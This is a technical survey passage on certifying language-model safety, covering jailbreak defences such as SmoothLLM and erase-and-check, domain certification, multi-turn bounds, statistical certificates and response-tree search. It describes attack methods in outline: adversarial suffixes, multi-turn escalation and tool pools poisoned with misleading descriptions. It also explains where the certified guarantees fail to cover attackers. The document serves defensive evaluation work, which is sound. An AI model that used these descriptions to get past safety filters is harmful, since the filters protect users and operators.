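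Even a unanimous vote would certify only six words at this deletion rate. To certify 128 edits with a simple majority, the deletion rate q must be above 99.4%. Huang, Marchant and colleagues certified that many edits with a malware detector that reads a program's bytes. The detector was correct and certified for 91% of files, using about 1,000 copies per file. Checking every edited version would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs. Programs are long enough to stay recognizable after such heavy deletion, but a typical sentence would have no words left.

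The software also has to estimate μ from a sample. If all 1,000 sampled copies agree, the true share is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. The certificate therefore has a stated confidence level rather than being a proof.

Masking words instead of deleting them works similarly. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for RanMASK, an earlier masking method, on AG-News articles. The certified radius in these results is the largest number of changed words at which the classifier still labels more than half of the texts correctly.

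| Share of words masked | Accuracy | Certified radius in words |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

Accuracy is about five percentage points lower for five words than for one. LipsLev, the edit-distance method described earlier, certified far fewer AG-News texts against two character edits. The two methods use different classifiers, and LipsLev's guarantee is a proof, but the gap illustrates the appeal of voting, which needs no layer-by-layer bounds. *RobustMask* (2025) applies masking to models that rank search results.

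### Voting on generated replies

A vote needs a fixed set of labels, and two generated replies are rarely identical. SmoothLLM is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. It changes random characters in N copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy, and takes a vote on whether the replies are jailbroken. Let α be the probability that a single random copy does not lead to a jailbreak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defence succeeds as

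sum of C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N−t) for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With nine copies, α = 0.8 gives a success rate of 98%, but α = 0.4 gives only 27%, which is worse than using a single copy.

The formula is exact, but α depends on the attack. The original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, say that this rarely holds. They allow the attack to survive with a small probability, which they model using data on real attacks. This is more realistic, but the guarantee then depends on the attacks they measured. The deletion certificate needs no such data, because it holds for every edit within its radius.

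### Erase-and-check

An attacker wants a harmful prompt to pass as safe but has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) use this asymmetry to replace the vote with a rule that labels a prompt harmful if any one check flags it.

Their method, erase-and-check, requires a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To guard against up to d tokens added at the end, the software runs the filter on the whole prompt and on the d shorter versions that lack the last 1, 2, …, d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose d is 20 and somebody adds 15 tokens to a harmful prompt P. The version without the last 15 tokens is exactly P. So if the filter flags P by itself, the software must reject the longer prompt, whatever the added tokens are. For a filter with random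 behaviour, the guarantee is

P(software rejects P + a) ≥ P(filter flags P) for every added text a of at most d tokens

The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on 520 prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, detected all 120 prompts it was tested on, though its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence.

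The guarantee does not cover rewordings of P, longer additions, or harmful requests that the filter misses even with nothing added. It also applies only to the prompt, so it does not limit what the model writes in reply to a prompt that passes the filter.

Kumar and colleagues extend the method to a block of tokens inserted anywhere and to single tokens scattered through the prompt. In both cases the software has to try every way of removing the additions. The table shows how many filter runs this takes for a prompt of 40 tokens, including any additions.

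| Where the added tokens may be | Up to 3 added tokens | Up to 20 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 118 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 10,701 | about 620 billion |

For a prompt of n tokens, the number of runs grows with d in the first case, with n·d in the second and with nᵈ in the third. On one graphics processor, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt for a block of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, it took 0.32 seconds for two, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six.

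More filter runs also mean more chances of a false alarm. "How do I shoot a portrait at night?" is harmless, but a filter might flag its first five words. With d = 20 and additions at the end, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. DistilBERT did well partly because its training data included shortened safe prompts. The test prompts, written by ChatGPT, were also easy. They averaged about 14 tokens and covered topics such as Halloween traditions and the life of Marie Curie. Real prompts are often much longer and closer to the line between safe and harmful.

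Kumar and colleagues compared their rule with a majority vote over the same shortened versions. The vote could certify additions of at most d/2 tokens, and often fewer, because the filter would have to flag most of the versions as harmful. They also tested a variant that saves computation by checking only a random 30% of the versions. It has no guarantee, but it caught more than 90% of harmful prompts with up to 20 tokens added by an automated attack. The filter alone missed all the prompts with 20 added tokens.

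### Domain certification

The methods described so far cover a limited set of changes to a prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain a bound that holds for every possible prompt, but the property is narrower. It requires that a chatbot built for one subject almost never give particular answers on other subjects.

Their algorithm, VALID, combines a general language model L with a small guide model G trained only on text about the permitted subject. L proposes a response y of N tokens to the prompt x. The software accepts it only if

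L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

where k is an adjustable threshold and G(y) is the probability that the guide assigns to the response without seeing the prompt. If the software rejects the response, L tries again, up to T times in all, and after that the system declines to answer. Each attempt can produce an accepted y with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so for the whole system M,

M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y) for every prompt x

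The right-hand side does not contain x, so no choice of prompt can raise it.

With k = 5 and T = 1, the software accepts a 20-token response if L's average probability per token (the geometric mean) is at most 32 times the guide's. If the response is on topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1/16, the limit is 2, so the response always passes because no probability exceeds 1. If the response is off topic and the guide gives each token only 1/1,024, the limit is 1/32, and the system can produce the response with a probability of at most (1/32)²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If an attack raises L's average above that limit, the software rejects the response. Short responses have weaker protection. For three tokens with a guide probability of 1/1,024 each, the bound is about 1 in 33,000.

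In the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, and G had 184 million. The off-topic responses were answers to general knowledge questions, and Emde and colleagues chose k so that each one in the test collection had a probability below a limit ε. They then measured the score on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, counting an answer only if L chose correctly and the software accepted the correct written answer.

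| Limit ε per response | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a system that handles ten requests per second and may give an off-topic answer from the test collection once a year. That calculation works for only one particular response, because the limit applies to each response separately. For a collection of 1,000 responses, the guaranteed maximum rate is 1,000 times higher. Across all possible off-topic responses, of which there are astronomically many, the limits could easily add up to more than 1, which would guarantee nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute this sum.

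The guide also doesn't take the question into account. In the paper's example, a tax chatbot could correctly answer "Once a year" to a question about how often a tax report is due, and the method might accept the same answer to a question about how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. The method can therefore keep a medical chatbot from explaining tax fraud, but not from giving dangerous medical advice, which is on topic.

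### Conversations with several turns

Most attacks on chatbots can take more than one message. In August 2026, Liu, Chong and colleagues proposed MTCR, a framework for whole conversations, in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. Let p be the lowest probability that the conversation stays safe for one more turn, over all safe situations and all messages the attacker may send. The probability that it stays safe for k turns is then at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this bound is 60% after 10 turns, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50.

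To slow this decline, MTCR divides conversations into modes, which are clusters of similar conversations in an embedding space. If each turn within a mode is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, each switch between modes is safe with probability at least γ, and there are at most τ switches, the bound becomes

(1 − δ)^(k−τ) · γ^τ

In the paper's example, p is 0.9 and a conversation has 20 turns, so the plain bound is 12%. With 17 turns at 0.98 and three switches at 0.7, the new bound is 24%.

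These numbers contradict the definitions. The rate p is the minimum over all allowed messages, including those that cause a switch, so it can't be 0.9 if some switches are safe with probability 0.7. With p = 0.7, the plain bound would be below 0.1%, and so would the new one if every turn were a switch. The gain therefore depends on switches being few, but an attacker may have good reason to keep changing the subject.

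MTCR's other improvement, safety persistence, has a similar problem. It uses the worst-case probability β that a conversation stays safe and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. Liu, Chong and colleagues prove a bound of βᵏ and say it is better than pᵏ when β is larger than p. But β is never larger than p, because p requires only the first condition, and meeting both can't be more likely than meeting one.

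They also combine β with the modes. By their formula, the combined bound is the mode bound multiplied by β once per switch, so it can't be higher than the mode bound. But their results for LLaMA-2 over five turns list 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for modes alone.

They tested six models, all released in 2024 or earlier. The attacker could make up to five character edits per message. The last column is the share of conversations that stayed safe under a scripted attack that moved gradually from harmless to harmful requests.

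| Model | Plain bound, 5 turns | MTCR, 5 turns | MTCR, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 30% |

For LLaMA-2, the MTCR figure fell to 0.02 after 20 turns. MTCR leaves the model unchanged, so it does not reduce its accuracy. A full run took about 2.5 hours per open model on one graphics processor.

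Even without the problems in the formulas, these figures would not be worst-case guarantees. Liu, Chong and colleagues estimated the safety rate within each mode from 100 random edits. A 100-character message in an alphabet of 30 symbols can have exactly five characters replaced in over 10¹⁵ ways, and an attacker would look for the worst one rather than pick at random. The theorem also requires the modes to cover every safe situation, but the researchers built the modes from 500 safe conversations and set each cluster's radius to include only the closest 90% of its members.

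The measured safety rates were all above the MTCR figures, but this is weak support for those figures because a stronger attack could have produced lower rates. Liu, Chong and colleagues cite an adaptive attack that succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against leading models. That attack rewrites whole messages, which exceeds the five-character limit, so the figure of 0.55 for GPT-4o does not apply to it. Researchers can avoid multiplying per-turn bounds by sampling whole conversations from a stated distribution, but the guarantee then covers only that distribution.

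## Statistical certificates over distributions of prompts

To produce a statistical certificate, researchers estimate how often a model fails on randomly chosen prompts instead of guaranteeing its worst-case behavior. They don't need the model's weights or a filter around it, so the method works for any model they can send prompts to.

### The procedure

Producing a certificate takes four steps.

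1. Define the prompt distribution, a random procedure for producing prompts.
2. Draw n prompts independently and run the model on each.
3. Apply an oracle to every response and count the failures, k.
4. Compute an interval for the true failure rate p.

The n draws behave like n tosses of a biased coin, so

P(exactly k failures) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)^(n−k)

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, consists of the failure rates consistent with the observed number of failures, k. For 95% confidence, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability. With 5 failures in 50 draws, the interval runs from 3.3% to 21.8%. If researchers repeated the procedure many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, whatever the model. This assumes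 a reliable oracle, since the oracle's errors carry over into the interval.

If no draw fails, only the upper limit matters. The probability of n clean draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 samples and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A limit of one in a million needs about three million samples with no failures, or 4.7 million with one failure. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, report that a certificate from 250 samples takes 10 to 20 minutes. At that speed, three million samples would take 83 to 167 days.

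Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes drawing responses from a substitute model q instead of the target model p and multiplying each result by p(x)/q(x). If the substitute gives a certain harmful response 1,000 times as often as the target, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure, and the average is still correct. The weighted results are no longer just zeros and ones, so the Clopper–Pearson formula does not apply. The estimate can also be far too low if the substitute rarely produces some of the target's harmful responses. The experiments cover single questions to models that do not reason before answering. Extending them to conversations would require a model of how users respond.

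### The Illinois certificates

Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has published the main series of papers on these certificates. The group ruled out layer-by-layer verifiers, including one that Singh had published in 2019, because they need access to the weights and lose too much precision in large networks. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an early paper in the series, also rejects randomized smoothing because it certifies the smoothed system rather than the model itself and requires far more computation. The paper calls checking every input futile because some input will always produce a biased response. The group therefore measures how often failures occur.

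Chaudhary, Jain and Singh certify how often a model correctly answers questions about texts in its prompt. They generate the questions from a knowledge graph, a network of entities linked by relations, such as a drug treating a disease. The sampler picks a small connected part of the graph and builds a question whose answer is the entity at its end. In one medical template, the model must name the drug that treats one disease but is unsuitable for patients with another. The prompt includes a text about each entity involved. In the harder version, the sampler shuffles these texts and adds a distractor, a text about an entity that a careless reader could mistake for the next step. The model chooses from several options, so the oracle can check its answer by matching strings.

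Each certificate covers one family of questions, such as all those that start from a particular entity. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers, averaged over 50 families from Wikidata5m, a graph of general knowledge. The fixed test uses 50 questions per family, without noise.

| Model | Fixed test | Random questions without noise | With shuffling and distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
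| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 80–89% | 64–75% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 80–89% | 62–74% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 61% | 50–63% | 33–45% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 38% | 30–41% | 22–33% |

The two large models scored much higher on the medical graph, with lower limits of at least 85% even with distractors. The work appeared at a conference in 2026 as *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*.

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each sample is a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. For example, two prompts ask the model to complete the same sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman. The sampler puts the same random prefix in front of both, and a detector compares the replies. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues use three kinds of prefix:

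- a random sequence of tokens
- a well-known jailbreak, mixed with instructions from other jailbreaks and with a few tokens changed at random
- a jailbreak with random noise added to its embeddings, which requires access to the model's embedding layer

Each certificate uses 50 samples. For sentences about professions under the mixed jailbreaks, the interval for the probability of an unbiased reply was 80% to 96% for GPT-4 and 92% to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A refusal counts as unbiased, and the bias detector agreed with human judges in only 76% of cases.

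Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certify the risk that a conversation produces dangerous information. Their main tests use 68 harmful goals, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote related but less harmful questions, of which the researchers kept 100. They linked questions with similar meanings, leaving out near-duplicates, and defined four ways to draw a conversation:

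- **Random questions:** any unused question can come next, and each has a 20% chance of getting a jailbreak prefix.
- **Path:** each question is linked to the one before it.
- **Path to a target:** the conversation also has to end with a question close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** after an answer, the next question is likely to be closer to the goal, and after a refusal, further away.

Each certificate uses 50 conversations, with GPT-4o as the judge. For the typical cybercrime goal, the interval for DeepSeek-R1's failure rate under random questions was 72% to 94%. For Amazon's Nova Premier, which had no failures in its 50 conversations, it was 0% to 7.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute Nova's result largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content. Three of the paper's six authors work at Amazon.

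In *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) study agents that choose from a large pool of tools. A search program draws up a shortlist, and the language model then picks a tool from it. A simulated attacker adds tools with misleading descriptions and revises them after seeing what the agent chose. Yeon and colleagues report that certified accuracy fell below 20% after one round of revision.

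This figure's meaning depends on whether it is a lower or an upper limit. *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, one version of the paper, presents a lower limit on accuracy as a measure of worst-case performance. But a lower limit of 20% doesn't show that an agent is unreliable, because the true accuracy could be much higher. A retitled version, *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, gives upper limits. These fell to about 20% for two kinds of manipulated tool pool, which shows that the agents usually chose wrongly there.

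### Lumos

The group wrote separate software for each of these certificates. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a small programming language for defining prompt distributions and computing certificates. One example certifies three-turn conversations on a graph of linked questions, as in the work of Wang and colleagues. The table shows the program in slightly simplified notation.

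| Line | Program | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G := Graph(N, E) | Builds a graph from the questions N and the links E |
| 2 | estimateProb δ n "Clopper-Pearson": | Requests an interval with confidence 1 − δ from n runs of the lines below |
| 3 | v₁ := sample(meas(N)) | Draws the first question, using the weights that meas assigns |
| 4 | v₂ := sample(meas(neighbours of v₁)) | Draws a question linked to the first |
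| 5 | v₃ := sample(meas(neighbours of v₂ except v₁)) | Draws a third question, linked to the second |
| 6 | g := v₁ + v₂ + v₃ | Collects the three questions |
| 7–8 | r₁ := L(q₁) | Sends the text of the first question to the model L and stores the response |
| 9–10 | r₂ := L(q₁ + r₁ + q₂) | Sends the conversation so far, followed by the second question |
| 11 | r₃ := L(q₁ + r₁ + q₂ + r₂ + q₃) | Does the same for the third question |
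| 12 | toEstimate(J(r₁) = 1 and J(r₂) = 1 and J(r₃) = 1) | Records a success if the judge J finds all three responses safe |

A small edit can change the specification. For example, restricting line 5 to questions close to the harmful goal would produce a path to a target. Writing the distribution as a program also makes its details visible. This program draws the first question first, whereas Wang and colleagues drew the last question first and worked backwards. The two procedures can give the same conversation different probabilities because some questions have more links than others.

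The interval is valid only if the n runs are independent and follow the same distribution. Lumos starts every run from the same state, but it can't guarantee this for outside tools such as the judge. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues therefore require tools to keep no memory between runs and not to change during the test. A language-model judge that kept its earlier verdicts in its context would break this rule.

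Lumos also produced new kinds of certificate. For example, in simulated right turns in the rain, the image-and-text model Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe driving advice with a probability of at least 90%.

### Conformal prediction in NNV

NNV's probabilistic method in VNN-COMP 2025 is based on conformal prediction, which uses only the ranking of random samples. Suppose a tester draws 99 random inputs and computes a score for each. The score of another input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is no higher than the 95th smallest of the original 99 scores is at least 95%.

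For an image classifier, the score could be the correct label's lead over the others. If the tester draws 9,999 random images from the allowed set, the probability that another random image has a smaller lead than all of them is at most 1 in 10,000. This probability is averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the draw of the 9,999 images. If all 9,999 leads are positive, the Clopper–Pearson bound limits the classifier's actual failure rate to about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

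NNV's conformal method scales better to larger networks and input sets than its proof methods, according to the tool description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce. NNV came fifth out of seven. A random sample can easily miss a counterexample that makes up a tiny part of the allowed set. The scoring discourages reliance on weak evidence to some extent, because a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one gains. Reporting a property as proved therefore raises a tool's score on average only if the tool is right more than 15 times out of 16.

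### Distributions and attackers

The same model can get very different certificates under different prompt distributions. The table gives the share of unbiased replies for Mistral and the share of harmful cybercrime conversations for the other two models.

| Model | Distribution | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Random prefixes | 92–100% unbiased |
| Mistral-7B | Mixed jailbreaks | 22–42% unbiased |
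| Claude Sonnet 4 | Random questions | 3–21% harmful |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Adaptive | 20–47% harmful |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Random questions | 72–94% harmful |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Adaptive | 54–81% harmful |

Adapting to refusals made the attack more effective against Claude but apparently not against DeepSeek, so no single distribution is the hardest for every model. None of these distributions describes ordinary use. A company could sample from its own chat logs instead, but the certificate would become outdated as its users changed.

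An attacker can choose prompts instead of sampling them from the certified distribution. A pool of 100 questions allows about ten billion five-question conversations. Even if 300 clean samples put the failure rate below 1%, up to 100 million of these conversations could be harmful, and an attacker needs only one. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates describe average behaviour, because their prefixes are not provably the worst possible. Wadhwa and colleagues, whose method BEAVER also bounds the risk over all responses to each sampled prompt, add that sampling seldom finds rare responses.

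A certificate of a high failure rate does not have this weakness, because attackers can draw from the same distribution as the researchers. If the failure rate is at least 72%, most random attempts will succeed, and a clever attacker can do at least as well. Statistical certificates are therefore better evidence that a model is unsafe than that it is safe.

### New model versions

A certificate applies to one fixed model. If the developer retrains or compresses the model, or a company changes its standing instructions, the failure rate may change, and comparing separate certificates often can't show whether it has. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh tested five open models before and after compressing their weights to 4 bits each. The two average intervals overlap in all 20 comparisons, but the compressed model's interval is lower, meaning worse, in 19 of them, so the compression probably did some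 harm.

It is more efficient to give both versions the same prompts. Amogh Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many test items a tester needs to show that two versions' accuracies differ by less than a margin m:

n = d · ((1.645 + 0.842)/m)²

Here d is the share of items that one version gets right and the other wrong. The formula gives the test an 80% chance of success if the true accuracies are equal. In one experiment, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but one version alone solved 9.1% of the problems and the other alone solved 8.5%. With m set to two percentage points, the test would need 2,730 problems.

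Amogh Singh examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, both versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right. An update could therefore leave a certified failure rate unchanged and still introduce failures on prompts that used to be safe.

### Many certificates at once

Each 95% interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate. With 68 goals and four distributions, Wang and colleagues computed 272 certificates per model, so on average up to about 14 of them could be wrong. These errors matter little for the medians they report, but they matter to anyone who picks out the goals on which a model looks safest.

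One remedy is to divide the 5% error probability among all 272 certificates. They then all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, but each interval becomes wider. For a goal with no failures in 50 conversations, the upper limit on the failure probability rises from 7.1% to 17%.

### Comparison with a benchmark

A well-run benchmark with error bars uses the same arithmetic as a statistical certificate. Its confidence interval is a certificate for a defined population if its questions are random draws from that population. If somebody chose the questions by hand, the error bars don't justify conclusions about other questions.

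The Illinois group still argues that certification differs from benchmarking. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues object that benchmarks cover few cases, that models may have seen the questions in training, and that the results guarantee nothing about other inputs. Wang and colleagues note that a benchmark with 20 fixed conversations can reveal at most 20 failures. By contrast, an interval of 40% to 60% implies that at least 40% of up to ten billion conversations are harmful, if all are equally likely. Researchers on the project describe this as a shift from "empirical spot-checking to statistical certification" in an article for a wider audience, also called *How catastrophic is your LLM?*

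The example overstates the difference, because 50 sampled conversations can reveal at most 50 failures. The conclusion about billions of other conversations comes from random sampling, which a benchmark could also use. The group's comparisons also suggest that the choice of prompts matters more than the label. In the knowledge comprehension study, the fixed test's score fell within the average interval for random questions without noise in 25 of 26 cases, though usually near the top. Scores dropped sharply only with distractors, which the designers had deliberately left out of the fixed test.

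Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 160 cybercrime certificates for DeepSeek-R1 with simpler tests. The certified lower limit was more than five percentage points above the failure rate on single questions in 157 cases, but above the rate on fixed conversations in only 22. Most of the increase in measured risk therefore came from testing whole conversations, which a fixed benchmark can also do.

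The argument about training data is stronger, because a sampler can produce new prompts for every test. How much this helps depends on which parts of a prompt are new. The bias certificates add random prefixes to sentences from two public datasets, so a model may have seen those sentences in training.

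## Bounds from searching the tree of possible responses

A statistical certificate can be wrong because the sample was unlucky. For a single prompt, a verifier can avoid this error by adding up the exact probabilities of responses instead of estimating them from a sample. Wadhwa and colleagues' method, BEAVER, does this by searching the tree of possible responses.

### Two bounds from an unfinished search

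Suppose the prompt is "Are you human?" and the oracle accepts any reply that says the speaker is an AI. Early in the search, the verifier has found two complete replies and an unfinished one.

| Text so far | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "No, I'm an AI." | 0.6 | Complete, accepted |
| "Yes, I am." | 0.1 | Complete, rejected |
| "Well," | 0.3 | Unfinished |

The unfinished text can continue in a huge number of ways, but the probabilities of all its continuations add up to exactly 0.3. The total probability of an acceptable reply would be 0.6 if the oracle rejected all of them and 0.9 if it accepted all of them, so the true value lies in [0.6, 0.9]. Suppose that "Well," can lead only to "Well, I'm an AI." with probability 0.2 and "Well, I'm human." with probability 0.1. Once the verifier has found both, nothing is left unfinished, and the two bounds meet at 0.8.

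In general,

lower bound = total probability of the complete responses that the oracle accepts
upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unresolved branches

Both bounds are valid after every step, so the search can stop at any time.

BEAVER keeps the partial responses in a trie, a tree in which responses with the same beginning share a path. The unresolved ends of this tree form the frontier. The search repeats the following steps.

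1. Pick the most probable branch on the frontier.
2. If it is a complete response, apply the oracle and update the bounds.
3. If it is unfinished, run the model once and add a new branch for each possible next token.
4. Stop when no branch on the frontier has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when the budget of model runs is used up.

This is branch and bound, with sets of responses in place of sets of inputs.

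Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the search with a toy model that writes commands for the command line. The oracle rejects any command that deletes files, changes permissions or reads the password file. The first run of the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "ls", which lists files, and 0.12 to "rm", which deletes them. BEAVER follows "ls" first. With ε = 0.08, it stops after eight runs, with bounds of 0.58 and 0.91. The 0.33 between the bounds is spread over branches that are each too improbable to expand.

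For some properties, the verifier can reject a whole branch at once because a bad beginning can never become an acceptable response. For example, a command that starts with "rm" is unacceptable however it continues. In the toy example, rejecting branches early saves three runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83. The first version of BEAVER worked only for properties of this kind. The current version accepts any deterministic oracle, but it has to wait for complete responses if a bad beginning could still turn into an acceptable one.

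Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order reaches the tolerance ε in fewer model runs than BEAVER's. Because a continuation is never more probable than the text it continues, a verifier must expand every unfinished text whose probability exceeds ε to leave no unresolved branch above ε, and BEAVER expands only those. The proof concerns the largest unresolved branch rather than the distance between the bounds, so another order can sometimes settle more prompts. In one test on code, a rule that favoured branches near known violations certified 73 prompts as safe, compared with BEAVER's 54, but used 30% more model runs.

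### The test on five models

The main experiment covers five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and the three oracles, for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxicity. Each task has 300 prompts, which combine a request with instructions designed to provoke a violation. Responses are at most 16 tokens long for email addresses and 32 for the other two tasks. BEAVER labels a prompt safe if its bounds show that the probability of an acceptable response is at least 0.9, risky if they show that it is below 0.9, and open if they show neither.

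| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: open | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

BEAVER left 40% to 54% of the code prompts open. The email task was much easier because a few addresses make up most of the probability. BEAVER needed only 15 to 26 model runs per prompt for that task and left at most 52 prompts open. The other two tasks took about two minutes per prompt, but BEAVER worked on 32 prompts at a time, so each task took less than 25 minutes in total.

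The researchers compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier that draws complete responses and adds up their exact probabilities. Drawing the same response again provides no new information. With the same maximum number of model runs, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts for toxicity and 1.2 times as many for code. For email addresses, the verdicts were nearly identical, but sampling took 13 times as many runs.

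The factor of 7.6 overstates BEAVER's advantage over sampling in general, because this baseline makes poor use of its samples. Its 2,500 runs are enough to generate at least 78 responses of up to 32 tokens. If 14 of 78 responses were toxic, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the toxicity rate would lie entirely above 10%, the threshold for a risky prompt. For Gemma, toxic responses made up at least 68% of the probability on average, so we would expect about 53 toxic responses in 78. Ordinary statistical certification would therefore have classified most of these prompts as risky too, with a small chance of error for each.

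Two runs of BEAVER with the same settings gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts, because the software that runs the model computes slightly different probabilities each time. Each run's bounds are exact only for the probabilities computed in that run.

The bounds also apply to only one way of sampling. Many chatbots use a lower temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable. With a temperature of 0.7 and only the most probable tokens allowed, the number of open code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and most of the others turned out to be safe. A company would therefore need to verify the settings it uses. Verification also requires access to the next-token probabilities, which rules out most models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

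### Why long responses are the obstacle

The amount of computation BEAVER needs depends on how many unfinished texts have a probability above ε. A complete response becomes less probable as it gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a response of 16 tokens has a probability of about 0.03, one of 32 tokens about 0.0008, and one of 100 tokens about 2 in 10 billion. Wadhwa and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.001 for code and toxicity, so BEAVER would never resolve the two longer responses.

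A lower tolerance helps, but it is expensive. For Qwen3-4B, each tenfold reduction in ε took five to seven times as many model runs.

| Tolerance ε | Model runs per code prompt | Average gap between the bounds | Open prompts out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.39 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.25 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.15 | 99 |

The number of plausible responses also grows with length. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes this growth with a branching factor B, the effective number of choices per token. A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have B = 2. For responses of N tokens, the effective size of the tree is Bᴺ.

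Yang and colleagues found that the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant typically cuts B by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a response can cut it from about 12 to 1.2. With B = 12, the effective tree would have almost 200 quadrillion responses at 16 tokens, far too many for a search like BEAVER's. With B = 1.2, it has about 18 responses at 16 tokens and 340 at 32, but 80 million at 100. B often falls further as a response goes on, but even at B = 1.05 the tree would have about 40 billion responses at 500 tokens.

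Long responses are less of a problem for proving that a prompt is risky than for proving that it is safe. One toxic word near the beginning makes every response that starts that way toxic, whatever its length. To prove that a prompt is safe, the verifier has to follow responses that make up 90% of the probability to their end. The experiments simplify this by treating a response as complete when it reaches the length limit. A safe verdict for toxicity therefore covers only the first 32 tokens, while a risky verdict also holds for longer responses.

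### A lower bound on rare harms

Following the most probable branch is a poor way to find a harmful reply that the model gives once in a million draws. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer the search towards such replies. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt and average the model's internal states over each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. The search then favours branches that are probable and whose internal state points in this direction.

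The direction isn't guaranteed to be right, but the bound is valid either way, because the verifier adds up only the probabilities of harmful responses it has found. A bad direction would lead to a lower total. Unusually, the method uses the model's internals to guide the search but not to prove the bound.

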